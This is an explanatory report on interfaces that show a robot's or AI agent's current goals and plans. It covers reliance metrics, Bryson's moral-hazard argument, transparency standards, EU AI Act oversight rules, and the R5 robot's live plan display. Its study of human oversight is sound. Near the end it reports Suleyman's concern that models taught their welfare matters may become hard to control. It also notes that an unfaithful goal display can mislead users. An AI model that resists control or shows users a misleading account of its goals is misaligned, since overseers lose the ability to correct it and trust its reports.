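# Showing users the current goals and plans of an interactive AI system, and whether this reduces over-trust

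## What a goal display is and how over-trust is measured

A goal display is any interface that shows the current goals or plan of a robot or AI agent while it runs. It can be a diagram on a screen, a line of text, a spoken sentence or an image projected onto the floor. Engineers use goal displays to find faults in their machines. Some researchers want to show these displays to ordinary users too, partly because users who can see a machine's goals might be less likely to treat it as a person or to trust it more than its abilities warrant.

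A goal display shows which goal is controlling a system at that moment. Suppose a small robot rolls to the middle of a room and stops. It may have broken down, be resting to save its battery, or be checking whether the warm shape in front of it is a human being. These look the same to someone watching, but a broken robot needs help, a resting one should be left alone, and one checking for a human needs the person to move about so that its sensor can confirm they are there. A goal display could, for instance, light up a box labelled "sleep" or "detect human". In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) gave visitors at a science centre much the same puzzle, asking them to watch a robot called R5 and say why it kept stopping.

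In this report, an agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A goal is the outcome or condition those actions serve. In a simple robot, it may be just a program entry with a priority and a trigger. Calling it a goal doesn't imply that the agent has wishes or feelings. A plan is the set of steps or rules that leads from the goals to the next action. A language-model agent is built on a large language model and acts through software tools, and its plan is often a written list of steps.

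A person who watches an agent forms a mental model of it, a working idea of what it does, why it does it and what it can do. Wortham and colleagues point out that a partly wrong model can still be useful if it predicts what the machine will do well enough to guide the person's actions. Ideally, the person would also know roughly how inaccurate the model is. Someone who thinks a stopped robot is mapping the room will expect it to move on when the map is done, so they will keep waiting if its motors have actually jammed.

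### What a live display does not do

A display of current goals is narrower than what many writers call transparency. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes and extends the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts what an agent can show into three levels. The first covers its current state, goals, intentions and plans. The second covers its reasoning and the constraints it took into account, and the third covers its predictions, with their chances of success and their uncertainty. A goal display in the strict sense needs only the first level. Many interfaces combine the levels, so it is hard to attribute any change in users to the goals alone.

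A live display shows a system's goals and plans while it is acting, when users can still step in. An explanation given afterwards comes too late to help them decide whether to do so, but it can correct their mental model for next time and may matter a good deal when people decide whom to blame.

The Principles of Robotics, published by a British research council in 2011, state that robots' "machine nature should be transparent", which could be read as requiring only an online technical manual. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, object that this puts the burden on users, who must find the manual, read it and understand it. They argue that users should be able to request, while the robot runs, an accurate account of its capabilities, its goals and its progress towards them, its sensor readings, its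 reliability and any unexpected events. They also discuss robots that alert people only when the robot behaves unexpectedly. Such alerts are useful because a machine can often detect that something has gone wrong without being able to diagnose it, but it is not guaranteed to detect every fault.

Verifying a system means establishing that it behaves as its specification requires, or that it is safe. Wortham and colleagues call the user's need for a good mental model "orthogonal" to this. A robot can pass every safety check and still confuse the people around it, and a display can show, clearly and correctly, that a machine is pursuing a dangerous goal. A good mental model also depends on the display's faithfulness, which is how closely the displayed goal matches what actually drives the behaviour. An unfaithful display can leave a user confident in a wrong mental model.

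### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, and it does not always lead to reliance, which is an action. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that gives the standard account, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People's beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes whether they intend to use the machine, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. But an operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on. People also sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, as Raees and Papangelis note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

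*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude. Lee and See object to that wording because it risks confusing the effect of trust with the effects of workload or self-confidence, which also affect what people do. Their definition of trust as an attitude suits the study of goal displays better, since a display may well change how people feel about a machine without changing what they do.

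Over-trust is trusting a system more than its abilities warrant, and over-reliance is accepting its output when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People can also trust automation too little. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

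The remedy for over-trust is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the current situation. A driver who knows that a lane-keeping system works 95% of the time, and trusts it exactly that much both on a clear motorway and in a snowstorm, has the right level of trust on average but too much in the snow. Lee and See distinguish three parts of the problem. Calibration is the match between trust and capability, resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and temporal specificity is whether trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A live display could plausibly help most with temporal specificity.

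Over-trust is hard to measure directly. A questionnaire can show that a user's trust is 5 on a seven-point scale, but not whether that is too much, so researchers often study behaviour instead. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance strictly as behaviour, usually unintentional.

### Three measures and an example

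When a system gives recommendations that are plainly right or wrong, three numbers describe how a person uses them. The vertical bar means "given that".

- Over-reliance = P(accept | system wrong)
- Under-reliance = P(reject | system right)
- Discrimination = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

Discrimination equals 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. It is 1 for someone who accepts all the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice, and 0 for someone whose acceptance does not depend on whether the advice is correct.

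In an invented example, a delivery robot reaches 18 junctions and at each one recommends a left or right turn to a human supervisor. Twelve recommendations are correct and six are wrong. Because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the correct turn. Ana accepts all 18 recommendations. Ben accepts 11 of the correct recommendations and one of the wrong ones. Carla does the job twice under the same conditions, first without a goal display and then with one.

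| Supervisor | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Discrimination | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 12 of 18 |
| Ben | 11 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 8% | 0.75 | 16 of 18 |
| Carla, no display | 8 of 12 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 12 of 18 |
| Carla, with display | 10 of 12 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 17% | 0.33 | 13 of 18 |

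Suppose that Carla's answer to a trust questionnaire also rises, from 4 to 5 out of 7. Her acceptance has gone up by the same 17 percentage points on good and bad advice, so she is no better at telling them apart, and her over-reliance has grown from a third to a half. A report on the display could still present it as a success, because she trusts the robot more, follows it more often and makes one more correct turn.

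Carla made one more correct turn because more of the recommendations were right than wrong. If a user's acceptance rises by d on both right and wrong advice, and the system is right a share p of the time, accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1), which is a gain whenever the system is right more than half the time. Had only six of the 18 recommendations been right, the same change in Carla's behaviour would have led to one fewer correct turn.

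Carla's case is plausible. Lee and See say that operators tend to trust automation when they can understand how it works and it seems able to achieve their goals. A goal display gives users information about how the machine works, but may give them very little about how often it succeeds. Their trust could then rise just because the machine is easier to understand.

Accuracy, agreement rates and trust scores therefore cannot show on their own whether a display reduces over-trust. Raees and Papangelis reach a similar view in a review of 22 experiments on AI advice. Eight of those experiments counted how often people agreed with the AI, a measure on which Ana would look like the best user, and eight counted how often people switched to the AI's answer.

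### Complications in the measures

Psychologists can split Carla's change more formally using signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) from a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it (c, where negative values mean a leaning towards acceptance). It uses a different scale from simple subtraction, so the results differ slightly. Carla's d′ rises from 0.86 to 0.97, while c moves from 0 to −0.48, so the display mainly made her more willing to accept advice.

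Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this method to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they adopted right advice only 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. In the terms used above, over-reliance was 20%, under-reliance was 66% and discrimination was only 0.14. Adding explanations, in 16 further experimental conditions, did not consistently improve discrimination.

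So people in these tasks were more prone to stick with their own first answer than to trust too readily. This may not apply to someone watching a robot, who usually has no first answer to stick with.

How reliance figures should be interpreted also depends on whether researchers record a person's first answer. Ben accepted 11 right recommendations, but if he would have turned the same way at nine of those junctions anyway, the robot changed his choice at only two. Some measures therefore count only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the system's. Raees and Papangelis found such measures in ten of their 22 experiments, and the simpler method of counting every recommendation in another ten. The two methods can give very different rates for the same behaviour. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports average over-reliance of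 1.7%, but this is a share of the cases where the team's own first answer was correct, so it should not be compared with Ana's 100%. When several AIs agreed on the same wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They argue that the usual definition counts errors people could not have avoided as over-reliance. If Ana knows nothing about the junctions, her best policy is to accept every suggestion, which gives her 12 correct turns, while tossing a coin would give about nine. The first measure still puts her over-reliance at 100%. Guo and colleagues would compare her with an ideally rational person who has the same information, and would find no over-reliance. They divide any shortfall from that person's results into a loss from following the AI too often or too seldom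 and a loss from following it in the wrong cases.

The objection is sound, so a high rate of over-reliance does not by itself show carelessness. In their framework, an explanation adds nothing for a perfectly rational user who already sees the case and the recommendation. A goal display may add something, because the system's goal can be a fact that the scene does not reveal. If the display showed that the robot was heading for its charging dock at the six bad junctions, Ana would have a reason to reject those six and keep the rest, and her discrimination could rise from 0 to 1.

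All these measures need separate decisions with known right answers. For an agent that acts by itself, letting it continue can count as accepting and stopping it as rejecting, which works tolerably well when an experimenter has planted the errors. The measures are less suited to conversation with a language model. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a user may accept one claim from a reply, ignore another and absorb the overall framing over many turns. For such cases they suggest other evidence, such as how much of the output the user keeps in the final text, whether the user checks sources and whether the outcome was good.

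### Anthropomorphism and moral hazard

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits such as thought, feeling or intention to something that is not human. Dale, Puzio and colleagues say that people do this to parts of nature as well as to technologies. Placani (2024) argues in *Anthropomorphism in AI* that it distorts judgments of trust and responsibility. Moral hazard here means a circumstance that tempts people to act wrongly, in particular to shift their own responsibility onto a machine. The term is also used in insurance, where people take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Unlike an insurer, a robot can neither pay nor be held responsible.

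## The aims of goal displays and the argument from moral hazard

Researchers give four main reasons for showing people a robot's goals. A display may keep people from mistaking the machine for something it is not, help them trust it to the right degree, let engineers find faults, and keep humans answerable for what the machine does. Moral hazard is a worry about answerability, but it is closely tied to deception, because people who mistake a robot for a person may also blame it as if it were one.

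### The fourth Principle of Robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who took part, recalls in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that officials worried the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The academics wanted something to show for their time, so they spent much of the final day writing five principles. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) put these online in 2011, and *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprinted them with their commentary.

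The EPSRC principles give duties to the people who design, sell and use robots, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics give them to the robots themselves. Under the second principle, humans are the responsible agents, and under the fifth, it should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. Under the fourth, designers should not deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and should make a robot's machine nature transparent. In a plainer version for the general public, "the illusion of emotions and intent" should not be used to exploit people.

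In their commentary, Boden and colleagues imagine someone who has grown attached to a robot toy. The manufacturer could then claim that the toy has needs or desires, and charge the family for meeting them. They allow robots that seem intelligent, and think them desirable in some cases, but they want anyone who owns or meets such a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. They found this principle the hardest to word, and left open whether people should get this information through a barcode, a public register or something else.

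The fourth principle does not mention goals, but Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, reads it as calling for clear descriptions of a robot's goals and intelligence to be available to any owner, operator or other concerned party. She explains that the drafters deliberately did not require this information to be constantly apparent, because many therapy robots and toys work by seeming alive. The drafters thought that if buyers had even indirect access to documentation through the internet, enough people would stay informed to prevent gross exploitation.

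Theodorou and colleagues proposed that users be able to inspect a robot while it runs. They reason that because people design artificial intelligence, it never needs to be mysterious in the way that products of evolution are. A screen that always shows the current goal goes further, since the user doesn't have to ask for it.

### What each aim requires

Avoiding deception requires less display than the other aims. Someone who has learned that a robot dog feels nothing does not need a screen that constantly repeats it, so a label or a good manual may be enough.

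Calibrating trust takes more than displaying goals. Theodorou and colleagues describe a care robot for elderly people. A patient who fears the robot may refuse to use it and miss a dose of medicine, while one who trusts it too much may keep depending on it after it breaks down. A display reading "deliver medicine" might reassure the frightened patient, but it would not warn the trusting one if the robot had dropped the pills and still had that goal. The trusting patient would also need to see the robot's progress and reliability.

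Wortham and Theodorou (2017), in *Robot Transparency, Trust and Utility*, mention another possibility, that people need to trust a robot only where it is not fully transparent, so more transparency would reduce the need for trust. This holds only if the user keeps watching the robot, and most people want a robot so that they can do something else.

Developers need the most detail. To debug a robot, they must see which action it selects, why, and how it moves from one action to the next. They may also want raw sensor readings, which would overwhelm most other users. Theodorou and colleagues therefore recommend letting users choose the level of detail. For a swarm of small robots, a casual user might see a single progress bar, while a developer could look up each robot's goals and sensor readings.

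On accountability, they give the example of an armed system that mistakes a civilian building for a terrorist hideout and decides to attack it. A live display may prevent the attack if the operator sees the decision in time. Otherwise the damage is irreversible, so they want accountability to cover redress and the prevention of further errors as well as blame. All of this requires a record of what the machine did, and a display provides one only if someone saves its contents. But hackers may steal the saved data, and companies or governments may use it to profile people.

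A record of the machine's goals also does not identify the person responsible for the machine. For this, Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one for cars, or a searchable online licence for every robot. Either would work without a goal display.

### Standards and law

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards, has tried to make transparency testable. Its transparency standard, IEEE 7001-2021, came out in March 2022, and IEEE (2022) lists it as active. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. This definition would rule out an unfaithful display. The draft sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators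 and lawyers.

Level 1 is in effect a manual for users, and level 2 is interactive training material. At level 3 the user can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. Only level 5 comes close to a running goal display. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) describes this level as a continuous explanation of the system's behaviour that adapts to the user's needs and context.

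The standard does not require anyone to go that far. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a robot with a recorder for accident investigators and nothing for its users would pass. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading, and want designers to report the level for each group. One of their worked examples is a hospital cleaning robot from an invented company. The robot's operators get a manual and an interactive guide, and its lights and sounds always show anyone nearby what it is doing, which amounts to a crude goal display.

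Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers in late 2021, before the standard came out, and only ten said they were likely to provide the continuous explanation of level 5.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have suitable interface tools so that people can oversee them while they are in use. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The article does not mention goals or plans, so a provider might meet part of the requirement with a goal display, or might instead use an alarm, training and a stop button.

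*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. An operator warned about over-reliance may still use an interface that encourages it.

Article 14 is not yet binding. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law. Article 50, which guards against deception by requiring providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system,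 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's timetable.

### Bryson's argument

Bryson became interested in the subject as a doctoral student at MIT, when she joined a humanoid robot project. The robot did not work, and she was astonished that people felt moral obligations to what was only a set of motors welded together in the shape of a human. She recalls this in an interview, Weng's *How do we regulate robo-morality?* (2016), where she defines a moral hazard as "something likely to make you do the wrong thing." She argues that attributing ethical status to AI is such a hazard because it lets manufacturers, builders and operators escape their responsibilities.

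Her argument, put together from several of her writings, runs as follows.

1. People readily take machines for persons, or for something close to persons.
2. Someone who takes a machine for a person may hold it responsible for harm.
3. Blame that goes to the machine relieves the people who made, sold, owned or operated it, so they have a motive to encourage the mistake.
4. They do not deserve this relief, because humans decide when and how to create a machine and are therefore responsible for it.
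5. If people could see the machinery, fewer would take it for a person, and blame would stay with the humans.

Bryson's examples of shifted blame come mostly from war. Soldiers, commanders and governments already dispute who is at fault for a death, and a weapon that counts as responsible would give all of them a "sink" for guilt. Citizens might blame a robot for deaths that were a politician's fault.

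She supports the claim about human responsibility by comparing robots to dogs and cars. If someone's dog or car kills a child, the owner is not guilty of murder, but the law can still hold the owner accountable for negligence or manslaughter. She sees no reason to treat a robot differently, even if it learns or behaves in ways its designers did not expect. A robot could not take its owner's place in court, because human punishment works through shame, pain and regret, which a well-designed machine need not have.

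This part of the argument is convincing and doesn't depend on any claims about psychology. The claim that blaming the machine relieves humans of blame is weaker, because it assumes there is a fixed amount of blame to share out. Someone who blames their printer may still demand a refund from the manufacturer. Only the claim that seeing the machinery weakens the illusion concerns goal displays, and in 2017 it was still largely a hope. Theodorou and colleagues call for further work to test their beliefs about transparency.

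Bryson also worries about what people think they owe to machines. In philosophy, a moral agent is a being that can be responsible for its acts, and a moral patient is a being to whom others can owe something. A baby is a patient but not an agent. People who mistake their robot for a moral patient might spend money on it that their children or parents need, or hire a house sitter to keep it from feeling lonely. They could do this without thinking that the robot is responsible for its acts.

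### Four predictions

The argument yields four predictions about people who see a goal display, compared with similar people who do not.

| Prediction | What to measure |
|---|---|
| More accurate mental models | Users' accounts of what the robot is doing and why, checked against its program |
| Less attribution of mind | Users' ratings of how far the robot thinks, feels or intends |
| Less over-reliance | How often users accept wrong advice or let a mistaken action continue |
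| More responsibility assigned to humans | How much users blame the maker, owner, operator and machine after something goes wrong |

A goal display can achieve each of these aims without achieving the next. A chess player who can see that a program is planning to trap her queen understands the program better, but she may also be more inclined to say that it wants her queen. In that case, the display has improved her mental model and also increased her attribution of mind to the program.

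People can also over-rely on a machine they regard as mindless. The crew of the Royal Majesty followed their navigation system off course without needing to think it was a person. Some people may even rely on a machine more because it seems free of human carelessness or spite.

Reducing over-reliance does not guarantee that people will blame the right party. A supervisor might learn from a display that a delivery robot often picks bad routes, and so stop it more often. If he then misses an error and the robot knocks over a cyclist, he may well blame the robot, more readily because he has so often seen it go wrong.

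The prediction about responsibility also needs care, because "humans" includes people with opposed interests. Suppose the robot's screen showed the bad route ten seconds before the accident. The manufacturer could then say that the supervisor saw the plan and did nothing. Blame would move from the machine to a human, as predicted, but perhaps to the wrong one. A display could therefore help a manufacturer shed responsibility, which is what Bryson wanted to prevent. Researchers testing her argument should ask separately about the responsibility of the manufacturer, owner and operator.

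Another reason to treat the predictions separately is that a small experiment could easily confirm that a display helps people understand a robot but fail to detect any effect on over-reliance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a display improves the accuracy of mental models by 0.8 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of accuracy lowers attribution of mind by 0.3, and that each standard deviation of attributed mind raises over-reliance by 0.3. If the display works only through this chain, it lowers attribution of mind by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 standard deviations and over-reliance by 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. That means 25 people per group for accuracy, about 280 for attribution of mind and about 3,100 for over-reliance.

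A display might also reduce over-reliance directly, regardless of what users think about the system's mind. For example, it could do so for Ana by showing that her robot is heading for its charging dock. That would be a good reason to build the display, but it would not support the moral hazard argument, in which people trust and blame machines wrongly because they take them for persons. Winfield and colleagues worry that transparency may instead make users over-confident, and cite a study in which tools for explaining a model had that effect.

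### Companion robots

Wortham and Theodorou raise a practical difficulty. Care home staff may use a companion robot as a tool to monitor a patient who values it as company. If she enjoys its company because she thinks it has a mind, a display that removes this impression may also remove the benefit. They suggest the impression might matter because people value companions who have interests of their own, whose attention shows people that they are worth something to the companion. Attention from a robot that openly exists only to keep someone company does not show this. They call this argument merely a hypothesis, and they planned trials in settings such as retirement homes to find out whether transparency makes people feel more or less bonded to a robot.

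Bryson replies that whether emotional engagement requires deception is an empirical question, and she doubts that it does. People become attached to characters in novels, and to objects that plainly cannot think. If experiments showed that a therapy depended on deceiving patients, its benefits could be weighed against its drawbacks. Wortham and Theodorou themselves mention that television provides something like company, although viewers know that the set has no agency.

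This is a good answer to the claim that companionship needs false beliefs, but it works less well for a display that is always on. A theatre audience knows that the actors are acting, but would still enjoy the play less if a screen above the stage showed each actor's next move. The EPSRC drafters avoided this problem by making the information available on request, but the people most taken in by a robot may be the least likely to ask. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) find that researchers still disagree about what counts as deception in social robots, and they regard the fourth principle as a step in the right direction that needs more detail.

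### Displays that suggest a mind

Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, doubts that people will see robots as tools just because designers make the machinery visible. Prescott cites a 1944 study in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving geometric shapes. The viewers described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, although nothing disguised the shapes. Prescott also cites the Tamagotchi, a digital pet whose simple two-dimensional animation gave people a strong urge to look after it.

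Goal displays have a particular problem here because they use words that people normally use about minds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes between explaining an object by the purposes it was made for (the design stance) and explaining it by its beliefs and goals (the intentional stance). If a robot's screen reads "detect human: priority 3, triggered by heat sensor", most readers would probably take the design stance. "I'm looking for you" invites the intentional stance, even though both messages describe the same entry in the program. The public version of the fourth principle warns against an illusion of intent, but it is hard to show a goal without suggesting some intent.

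A defender of goal displays can answer that the intentional stance is often harmless. Someone can say a chess program wants the queen without thinking it will be sad to lose. Prescott cites some evidence that people more readily see robots as having beliefs and goals than as having inner experience. If that is right, experimenters should measure these two kinds of attribution separately. A display might lead more people to say a robot has intentions and fewer to say it has feelings, and the two changes could cancel out on a single scale for "mind". The increase in attributed intention would be more worrying where blame is concerned, since people usually blame deliberate harm more than accidents.

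A display might partly remedy this by naming the person or organisation that set the goal, for instance "deliver medicine, set by the ward pharmacy". This would remind the viewer that the goal came from a human. Bryson's argument depends on this point, which a display of the goal alone omits.

### Doubts about moral status

Bryson's argument assumes that it is a mistake to attribute moral status to a machine. People who are unsure whether AI systems could suffer reject that premise. Prescott points out that robots might one day have significant psychological capacities while people still see them as tools. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argued that engineers could unknowingly build machines that suffer. If that happened, a display that made people attribute less mind to a machine would make their error worse. In any case, a list of a machine's current goals is poor evidence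 of whether it feels anything.

Bryson replies that builders should leave out any motives that involve suffering, such as fear of injury or longing for status. She stays agnostic about whether machines have experiences, and her argument does not depend on proving that they have none. In her view, people construct both machines and moral systems, so they can choose to build AI to which they owe nothing. This is persuasive for a robot whose drives an engineer writes one by one, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which learns from a vast amount of human writing and whose developers do not choose each tendency separately.

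Doubt about the moral status of AI systems weakens Bryson's claim that humans must answer for what those systems do much less. A dog can suffer, and its owner is still responsible when it bites someone. A person could therefore take the possible suffering of AI systems seriously and still agree with Bryson about responsibility.

The same dispute is now going on in public. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (*Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, Catholic World News, October 2026). This is very close to Bryson's position.

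Earlier that month Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its Claude models. *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban puts a duty on users and does not make the model responsible for anything. It could even be justified by what Bryson calls the best argument she knows against her own view, that people who mistreat something humanlike may come to treat humans or animals worse. But it may also encourage users to see the model as a someone, which is the first step in the moral hazard she describes.

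Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", according to *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (TechSpot, December 2026). He thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. His objection differs from Bryson's because it concerns how the models will behave, so experiments on how people assign blame could not settle it.

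## How a robot's written plan is put on show

Under Bryson's argument, a display has to show what actually drives the machine. Such a display is easiest to build when an engineer has written each goal into the program as a separate entry, because other software can read the entries while the robot uses them. R5, the robot in the science-centre puzzle, is programmed this way. It is a cheap tracked vehicle with distance sensors, a heat sensor, a moving head and a coloured headlight. It searches a space for people, as a sturdier machine might after a building collapse.

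### The six drives

R5 runs on a reactive plan, which is a stored, prioritised set of goals and the conditions that trigger them. Many earlier robots sensed the world, built a model of it and worked out a complete plan before moving. Wortham, Gaudl and Bryson (2019) point out in *Instinct* that such a robot cannot keep up if its surroundings change faster than it can plan. Their planning software, also called Instinct, instead rechecks the same stored plan several times a second (generally eight in their experiments with R5) to find which part applies now.

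The plan's top-level goals are called drives. Each drive has a priority and a releaser, a set of conditions that must hold before it can run. Wortham and colleagues list R5's six drives from highest to lowest priority.

| Drive | Releaser | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | It is close to an obstacle and is not busy confirming a human | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
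| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps because the robot has jammed | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | It is moving but its head is not scanning | Scans ahead for obstacles |
| Detect Human | It has gone some distance since it last confirmed a human, there is an obstacle ahead, and it senses heat | Moves about and shows coloured lights, to get the person to move |
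| Emergency Avoid | The infrared sensors at its corners pick up something close | Reverses a little, then turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | It is not sleeping | Drives around, slowing and turning for obstacles |

Sleep comes first in the list, but its priority starts very low and climbs steadily until R5 has slept. A display that lists the drives in a fixed order can therefore mislead users, since the drive at the top may currently be the least urgent. R5 also sleeps only near an obstacle, so that it does not shut down in the middle of a floor where someone could trip over it.

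On each cycle, the planner gives control to the highest-priority drive whose releasers hold. Each drive has a tree of smaller steps that ends in actions such as "turn by this angle". A turn takes much longer than an eighth of a second, so the action returns "in progress" and the planner keeps checking the other drives. If the releasers of a higher-priority drive come to hold, that drive takes over on the next cycle. The interrupted drive stores the step it had reached and can continue from there if that step's conditions still hold.

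### From the planner to the screen

The Instinct planner has six callbacks, which are functions it runs when particular events occur. Five report that an element of the plan is executing, has succeeded, has failed, has produced an error or is still in progress. The sixth reports what the robot's senses are returning. R5 sends these reports as text over WiFi to the Instinct Server, a program on a separate computer. The robot's processor has only 8 KB of working memory, so the planner refers to each element by number. The server replaces the numbers with names and saves the result in a log.

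ABOD3, a plan editor from the same research group, reads the log or the live feed and draws the plan as a tree of labelled boxes. According to Theodorou and colleagues, a box flashes when the planner calls that element, glows according to how often the planner has called it recently, and then dims over a period the user can set. Because R5 records the time of every event in milliseconds, ABOD3 can also replay the display in sync with a video of the robot.

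Reporting slows the planner. It ran at 20 cycles a second when every element reported every event, and reached 40 with less reporting. The slowdown did not affect R5, which needed only eight cycles a second, but it could matter for a faster machine.

### An encounter with a bucket

Suppose R5 is crossing its pen when it encounters a bucket. The account below follows the published plan, but the timings are invented. The screen is the simplified version that the experimenters showed to the public, which hides most of the tree and shows little more than the six drives.

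At first the robot, R5, is roaming, and the Roam box glows steadily because the planner calls Roam on almost every cycle. If the head stops scanning, Moving So Look takes over just long enough to restart the scan, and the Moving So Look box flashes. The screen does not show R5's speed or how far ahead its sensors reach. It also shows no destination, because Roam has none. If a viewer thinks R5 is heading for the far corner, the word "Roam" is the only thing on the screen that suggests otherwise.

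Roam can normally steer around obstacles, but this time the scanning head misses the bucket and an infrared sensor at one corner detects it. Within about an eighth of a second, Emergency Avoid takes over from Roam and its box lights up. The viewer can see that the robot's goal has changed and can guess the reason from the label. The screen doesn't show which sensor caused the change or what the obstacle is. R5 can't identify the obstacle either, since it detects only reflected infrared light.

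Without the screen, a viewer could easily think that R5 was starting Detect Human or Sleep at this moment. Detect Human might have taken over if the obstacle had been someone's leg, and Sleep might have done so if R5 had not slept for a long time.

R5 now backs away, compares its infrared readings and turns left because that side is clearer. If this takes three seconds, the planner goes through about 24 cycles, and the Emergency Avoid box stays lit throughout. The public screen leaves out the comparison, so viewers cannot tell why the robot turned left. An engineer could open the hidden part of the tree to follow the steps and look at the sensor information. If the tracks jammed while R5 was reversing, Protect Motors would take over because it has a higher priority.

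Once the way is clear, Roam becomes active again. Its box brightens while the Emergency Avoid box fades, so for a moment both are lit, although only one drive can be active in any cycle. The fading light shows someone who has just looked up which drive was active a second ago, but it could also make R5 seem to be doing two things at once.

The public screen never shows what R5 will do next. The plan contains sequences of steps, such as stopping, signalling for help and then waiting, but they are in the hidden part of the tree. The plan does not fix which drive will run next, because that depends mostly on what the robot senses. A viewer who has learned the priorities and releasers can try to predict what R5 will do, but without help from the screen.

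### Where a faithful display can still mislead

ABOD3 is faithful in an important respect, because its boxes light up in response to the same planner events that control the robot, rather than following a separate account of the robot's behaviour written for the public.

The labels are there for human readers, and the planner ignores them. If an engineer renamed Sleep as "Meditate", R5 would behave exactly as before, but viewers might form a very different idea of it. Even the existing labels overstate what the robot can do. "Detect Human" means that the robot checks for something warm that moves, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal would also pass the test.

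The plan may also be only a small part of what makes a robot work. ABOD3 explains R5 well partly because R5 is simple, but in this kind of design a single action can start a complicated mapping or route-finding program, which has no tree of boxes of its own. If an engineer put a neural network behind one of R5's actions, the screen would show when the robot used the network but not how it worked.

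The display has already proved useful to engineers. R5 would occasionally run into an obstacle that it should have avoided, and the fault was hard to reproduce. Wortham and colleagues watched the robot and the live trace together when it happened, and found that two drives were interfering with each other. An engineer who tested each drive separately could easily have missed this. In *Robot transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson observe that designers struggle to work out what their own robots are doing just by watching them.

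### How much detail to show

R5 goes through its plan eight times a second, or 480 times a minute, and each pass can call several elements at different levels of the tree. Theodorou and colleagues put the total for this type of planner at up to thousands of calls a minute, too many to follow individually. The glow in ABOD3 merges many calls into one level of brightness. This makes the display readable, but a drive that takes control for a single cycle appears only as a flicker.

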